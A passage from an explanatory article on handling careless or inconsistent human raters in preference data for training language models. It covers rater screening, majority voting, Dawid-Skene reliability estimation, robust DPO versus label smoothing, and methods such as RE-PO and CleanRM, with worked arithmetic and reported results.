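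Understanding the task doesn't guarantee careful choices either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports a study in which 143 people compared short sequences of moves in a simple game. The researchers removed 58 people for poor scores on a comprehension test. They removed another 35 who had preferred sequences that included a highly undesirable collision with a sheep, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. That left 50 people. The study shows how many people a strict screen can exclude, although the participants weren't judging text.

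In OpenAI's summaries project, the researchers put more effort into training raters. New raters were paid to label a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a pool that other raters also answered, and the researchers used disagreements to give feedback. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

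The project used these measures together, so their separate effects are unknown. Its figures suggest that discussion increases agreement. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest when they worked alone, and on about 95% when they talked the comparisons over. Some of that increase may come from people giving way to a confident colleague. Leaving out the labels of raters with poor agreement did not obviously improve the reward model.

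### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain their choices slows down random clicking and gives researchers something to check. *Whose Preferences?* used raters' explanations to identify answers that seemed to come from people. Raters for Community Alignment explained every choice during training and 28% of choices afterwards. Auditors graded samples of these explanations, and the researchers removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor ones, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI.

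*PrivacyAlign* required an explanation for every item and used a language model to flag vague ones. The researchers reviewed each rater with many flags and, if they confirmed the problem, deleted all of that rater's work. Screening with a model makes it practical to check every explanation, but a rater can easily use a chatbot to write a specific-sounding reason for a random choice. Wu's experiment with swapped answers found that people can also write convincing reasons for choices they never made.

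None of these projects compared labels collected with and without explanations, so it is unclear whether writing reasons makes raters more careful. Having to explain a choice could also change which qualities raters value, because some are easier to put into words than others.

It may matter when in the task raters write. In OpenAI's summaries project, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities a rater who had already read the post might overlook. It also made it hard to choose between summaries without reading them.

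In *PrivacyAlign*, raters submitted a choice and a reason, then saw an AI-generated comparison of the information in the two answers and could revise their choice. This could help a rater who had missed a detail in a long answer. But it could also push raters towards the AI's view, and raters who expect a comparison have less reason to read closely the first time. A developer using this design would benefit from keeping both choices, to see how often the comparison changed raters' minds.

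### Ties, strength ratings and shorter tasks

If raters have no way to report a tie, their choices on close pairs look like real preferences. OpenAI's 2022 interface encouraged raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality, and the team left those pairs out of the reward model's training. AlpacaFarm gave raters no way to mark a tie and asked them to use its "slightly better" options as little as possible.

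A tie button also lets lazy raters avoid choosing. That may be an advantage, because the developer can discard a careless tie, while a careless choice stays in the data and may be wrong. But the developer still pays for the discarded label, and loses real information if raters call a tie whenever a comparison is hard. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a separate "unsure" option and advise against penalizing raters who use it. If many raters are unsure about the same item, the instructions or the item may be flawed.

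Strength ratings have better evidence behind them. Raters in the summaries project used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. Labels given with high confidence improved the reward model more than labels given with low confidence, though the low-confidence labels were still worth including. People use such scales differently, so the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each rater, above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time.

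Breaking a judgment into parts might make careful rating easier. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, because people otherwise judge by whichever quality they happen to notice. But Zhao and colleagues found with their four students that scoring separate qualities doesn't guarantee agreement.

Shorter sessions are a sensible precaution against tiredness, but session length seems mostly a matter of custom. *PrivacyAlign* gave raters six items at a time, the Prolific experiment nine and AlpacaFarm fifteen, and none of them compared different lengths. A developer could cheaply test whether raters tire by placing gold questions at random through long sessions and checking whether raters miss more of them towards the end. The questions would need to be hard enough for a tired rater to get wrong.

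## Correcting for unreliable labels after collection

After collecting labels, a developer can still combine several labels on the same pair, trust some raters more than others, or change how training treats a label. These methods work much better against random errors than against errors that raters share, and several can misclassify an unusual opinion as carelessness.

### Several labels on each pair

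The simplest correction is to have several people judge each pair and take the majority vote. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%). With five raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

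Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that majority voting implicitly assumes equally reliable raters and independent errors. A shared shortcut breaks the second assumption. Suppose that on one pair in ten, every rater picks the worse answer because it is longer, and that their other errors are independent. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, but extra votes help less:

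| Raters per pair | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if half the errors come from a shared shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 90% |

Voting is also an inefficient way to remove random errors. The number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Taking the majority of three labels cuts ε from 20% to 10.4%, so a developer needs only 57% as many pairs. But each pair needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises by about 70%. If new pairs cost nothing to produce, a developer who only wants to average out random errors should label more pairs once each.

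Repeated labels are useful because they show where raters disagree. A plain majority vote discards that information because it treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous result.

### Stable averages from unreliable labels

Averages over many pairs can be very stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at the start of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, with one label kept for each pair and question.

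To test how stable the results were, the researchers randomly split the conversations into two halves and calculated a preference score for each of the four positions in each half. They did this 100 times and measured how well the two halves' scores matched. For overall preference, this split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't.

Those figures are four averages, each based on hundreds of comparisons. In the version without the label, the late position scored 0.352 and the end position 0.281. If we ignore ties and order effects, these scores mean that raters chose the late position over the end only about 56% of the time, so a single label on that choice is a poor guide to the average preference.

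High split-half reliability doesn't rule out carelessness either. By the same calculation, raters chose the late position over the start about 73% of the time. Raters who chose it 88% of the time when careful, but guessed on 40% of pairs, would have the same overall rate. The same 12 people labeled both halves, so any habit they shared would have made the halves match better.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

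Votes from more careful raters should count for more. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose answer B. The chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, A is now four times as likely as B to be the better answer, although it lost the vote.

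A developer rarely knows these accuracy rates in advance. In the 1970s, the statisticians Dawid and Skene found a way to estimate them from the labels alone. The method often starts by taking the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer. It then counts how often each rater agrees with those answers, weights the votes accordingly, works out new answers, and repeats until the results settle. For each rater, it keeps a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each label for each true answer. The table can show, for example, that a rater calls a tie whenever a choice is hard.

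The method assumes that raters make errors independently of one another, given the true answer. If most raters use the same shortcut, it can rank careless raters above careful ones. Suppose three raters always pick the longer answer without reading either one, while two careful raters prefer it on 60% of pairs. The longer answer wins every vote, so the three careless raters appear to be 100% accurate and the two careful raters only 60%.

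Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene method to preference pairs. They estimated whether the better answer was A, B or neither, and dropped the estimated ties. They also gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and compared several versions. AI judges scored the results on two standard tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

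| How the researchers used the labels | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All raters counted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Extra weight for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated rater reliability only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated preferences. The weights had less effect, partly because even a pair on which reliable raters split evenly keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. The full method raised the length-adjusted win rate in all 12 combinations of two language models, two datasets and three training methods, and raised the Arena-Hard score in 10 of them.

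It is less clear that the method worked by identifying careless people. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues grouped the labels by their position in the list, as if all the first labels came from one person and all the second labels from another. The method still helped. They argue that these groups differed systematically, but the gain may have come largely from dropping disputed pairs. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. A stricter test would compare the method with dropping the same number of disputed pairs by a simple vote count, to see whether the reliability estimates add anything.

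Individual raters' scores also need careful interpretation. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646, while guessing among three options would give about 0.33. Some raters scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labelled very few pairs, so removing the lowest scorers would mostly remove people with little data.

Huang and colleagues say that a rater who happened to get many ambiguous pairs won't be unfairly penalized. The model can estimate that a pair's true answer is a tie, which gives some protection. But in the standard Dawid-Skene model, a given rater is equally likely to err on every pair with the same true answer, so a rater who judged mostly close pairs with a real winner would still look worse than one who judged easy pairs.

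### Using a model to check the raters

When each pair has only one label, a developer can compare that label with a model's prediction instead of with other raters' labels.

Meta did this for a chatbot called BlenderBot 3x. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, collected 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from members of the public. They trained a model on part of the data, predicted the reactions in the rest, and removed users whose reactions disagreed with the predictions too often. They then trained reward models and tested them on messages that three crowd workers had unanimously called good or bad:

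| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All public reactions | 80.7% |
| Public reactions after removing users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowd worker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowd worker labels and filtered public reactions | 89.2% |

Removing users improved results by 1.3 points, while switching to about a quarter as many labels from crowd workers improved them by 8.1. Some of that larger gain may come from the test, because crowd workers supplied its answers. The unanimity rule also excluded messages that people disagreed about, so the test could hardly reveal harm from removing users with unusual opinions. Such users may have been common, since crowd workers rated as good 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical.

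Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, reduce the influence of doubtful labels instead of removing people. Their method uses the language model in training as a second opinion. If a is the rater's estimated reliability and p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, then

chance that the label is right = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)]

For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.8 is 97% likely to be right. If the model gives the label a probability of only 0.05, it is 32% likely to be right, so training gives more weight to the other answer. The method then updates the rater's reliability to the average probability that their labels are right.

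On MultiPref, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues flipped labels at random and found that the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

Random flips are the easiest errors for this method to correct. If the language model already favours long answers, it will treat a careful rater's choice of a short answer as unreliable and the choices of a rater who always picks the longer one as reliable. Each round of training can then strengthen the bias. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned, though they didn't observe this in their experiments.

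These results are the best evidence so far that filtering or weighting raters improves a trained model, but all three projects relied on agreement with other raters or with a model, and none selected raters by whether they repeated their own choices. However, OpenAI saw no obvious improvement in its summaries project after leaving out raters with poor agreement.

### A loss that allows for flipped labels

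A developer can also keep every label and change the training loss. DPO trains a language model directly on the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derived a version of its loss, which they call robust DPO, that corrects for labels being flipped at a known rate ε.

Write ℓ(A) for the ordinary loss when the label says A, and ℓ(B) for the loss when it says B. The aim is to find corrected losses, L(A) and L(B), that equal the ordinary losses on average after random flips. If a careful rater would have chosen A, the label says A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. The same reasoning applies if the careful choice is B, so there are two conditions:

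(1 − ε) × L(A) + ε × L(B) = ℓ(A)

(1 − ε) × L(B) + ε × L(A) = ℓ(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(B). The factor left in front of L(A) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which simplifies to 1 − 2ε. So

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(label) − ε × ℓ(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed one. If the model puts A ahead of B by a gap of 1, ℓ(A) is 0.31 and ℓ(B) is 1.31, so the corrected loss is −0.02 for a label favouring A and 1.65 for a label favouring B. If A is the careful choice, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, which is exactly the loss from a correct label.

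Label smoothing is an older and simpler technique. It treats every label as slightly uncertain, so with ε = 0.2 a label for A counts as 80% of a vote for A and 20% of a vote for B. The formula is similar, except that it adds the loss for the reversed label where robust DPO subtracts it:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × ℓ(label) + ε × ℓ(reversed label)

This small difference matters a lot. On the pair above, each label pushes the gap towards the answer it favours, and the methods differ in how hard:

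| Method, with ε = 0.2 | Push towards A from a label for A | Push towards B from a label for B | Average push towards A if A is the careful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Label smoothing | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

Robust DPO reproduces the average push of 0.27 that error-free labels would give. Label smoothing further shrinks gaps that random errors have already shrunk. For example, if flipping 20% of the labels has cut a gap from 2.20 to 1.05, smoothing cuts it again to 0.59.

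Smoothing has a different advantage, which is that it limits how certain the model becomes. When each pair has one label, a large model can memorize that label and grow ever more certain of it, but smoothing stops the gap from widening past 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Robust DPO has no such limit. Its push to widen the gap never falls below 0.33 at this flip rate, so a model that memorizes labels will keep widening the gaps, including those on wrong labels.

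This may help explain why experiments disagree. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored the model's reviews from 0 to 1. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on error-free labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for smoothing. The test favoured robust DPO because the researchers had flipped the labels themselves and knew the rate. On Anthropic's 2022 data, where the error rate is unknown, robust DPO also did better than ordinary DPO and smoothing.

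Cao and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained on pairs with automatically generated labels, and AI judges gave these length-adjusted win rates:

| Method | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| *RE-PO* | 35.5% | 44.1% |

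The largest gain in the table, 7 points for *RE-PO* on Mistral, depends on the method's settings. Changing either the assumed starting reliability or the speed of its updates reduced the gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points. No human raters produced these labels, so the results show how the methods handle imperfect labels in general rather than how they handle careless raters.

### When the error rate is wrong or varies

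Robust DPO needs a value for ε, and there is little agreement on what it should be. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 5 to 20% covers most real labelling, while Cao and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on Anthropic's data and got the best results with 10%. They chose it by accuracy on test labels that also contain errors, so it doesn't measure how often raters were wrong.

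Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the error. If careful raters prefer answer A 90% of the time and the true flip rate is 20%, A wins 74% of labels, and correcting for 10% flips raises that only to 80%. Assuming too high a rate can be worse. If the true rate is 10%, A wins 82% of labels, and correcting for 20% flips raises that to 103%. No finite gap between the two answers' scores corresponds to a share above 100%, so training keeps widening the gap.

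The same thing happens when errors depend on the pair. Skimmers make few mistakes on obvious pairs and many on close ones, but robust DPO applies one rate to all of them:

| Pair | Careful raters who prefer A | True flip rate | A's share of labels | Share after correcting for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 99% | 2% | 97% | 128% |
| Moderate | 90% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| Close | 60% | 40% | 52% | 53% |

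The correction is much too large for the obvious pair and barely helps with the close one. It also can't turn a minority of labels into a majority, because it only moves each share further from 50%. If a better but shorter answer gets only 49% of labels because some raters always choose the longer one, correcting for 20% flips lowers its share to 48%.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the more cautious approach of treating the measured preference on each pair as uncertain and training the model to be robust to errors in it. The paper argues that more data is unlikely to remove this uncertainty, partly because the same rater can judge differently at different times. This is right about biases that raters share, but too pessimistic about random inconsistency, which averages out over enough labels.

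A developer could instead use a small number of trusted labels to estimate a separate error rate for each item. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ratings of single answers as good or bad. For each answer, a small network predicts the chance that it was marked bad if it was good, and the chance that it was marked good if it was bad. The method uses these error rates to correct the labels for expected errors, then adjusts the network to reduce differences between the corrected labels and the trusted labels of similar answers. It then trains a reward model with a corrected loss like the one in robust DPO, but with different error rates for each answer.

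To test it, the researchers took three public datasets, set aside 5% of the training labels as trusted, and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that depended on the answer. They measured R², the share of the variation in the unaltered test labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
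|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate rates helped much more than a single one. Language models trained with the resulting reward model also behaved more safely. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 for safety, compared with 0.665 when the reward model had no correction.

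This is good evidence that allowing for differences between items helps when the errors follow such a pattern. It is weaker evidence about careless people, because software flipped the labels. The "trusted" labels were also sampled from each dataset's original labels, so they matched the test's standard perfectly. In a real project, they would come from experts, whose tastes may differ from users'. If 5% of the labels had to be trusted ones, a project with 100,000 labels would need 5,000 from experts. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work.

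Trusted labels are still the most promising remedy here for shared shortcuts, because they add information that the other labels lack. If experts consistently choose the shorter answer where ordinary raters choose the longer one, a method of this kind could learn that the ordinary labels are unreliable on such pairs. But *CleanRM*'s formula assumes that the two error rates for an answer add up to less than 100%, so it too would fail where most labels are reversed.

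### When the outlier has a different opinion

All these methods rely on some idea of a correct label, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that an objective truth doesn't always exist, for example when people judge art. In an example from *CleanRM*, one reply offers practical help and another offers reassurance. Pan and colleagues call both appropriate, yet they treat practical help as the true preference and a vote for reassurance as a possible error.

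Suppose 80% of raters prefer brief answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, and this preference decides their choice on a fifth of pairs. A careful rater from the minority matches the majority's careful choices on 80% of pairs, and so does a majority rater with a care rate of 0.6. Repeated pairs can distinguish these two raters, but a filter based on agreement can't, as with expert review.

Removing raters in the minority makes people appear to agree more than they do. Before the filter, 80% of careful labels on the disputed pairs favor the brief answer, which gives a score gap of 1.39. Afterwards, all of them do, and the data no longer shows that anyone wanted more detail. *RE-PO* can go further and count a minority rater's label as a vote for the answer they rejected.

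A single reward model has to favour one answer, and if raters split 80-20 and all judge the same pairs, the brief answer wins whether or not the minority is filtered out. When opinions are closely divided, though, a filter that removes slightly more people from one side can change the winner. The minority may also be better informed. If only a few raters know that a medical answer is dangerous, a method that rewards agreement will give their warnings less weight.

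Huang and colleagues' method dropped 1,753 more pairs from MultiPref than equal voting did. Some of the discarded pairs probably recorded real preferences, since many disagreements in that dataset seem to come from differences in taste over length, format and detail. Huang and colleagues say their estimated preference isn't meant to force a single correct answer, and dropping a disputed pair is milder than training the model against the outvoted raters' preferences. A developer could reduce the risk of losing real preferences by estimating reliability only from repeated pairs and questions with near-certain answers, then keeping reliable raters' labels even where they disagree.
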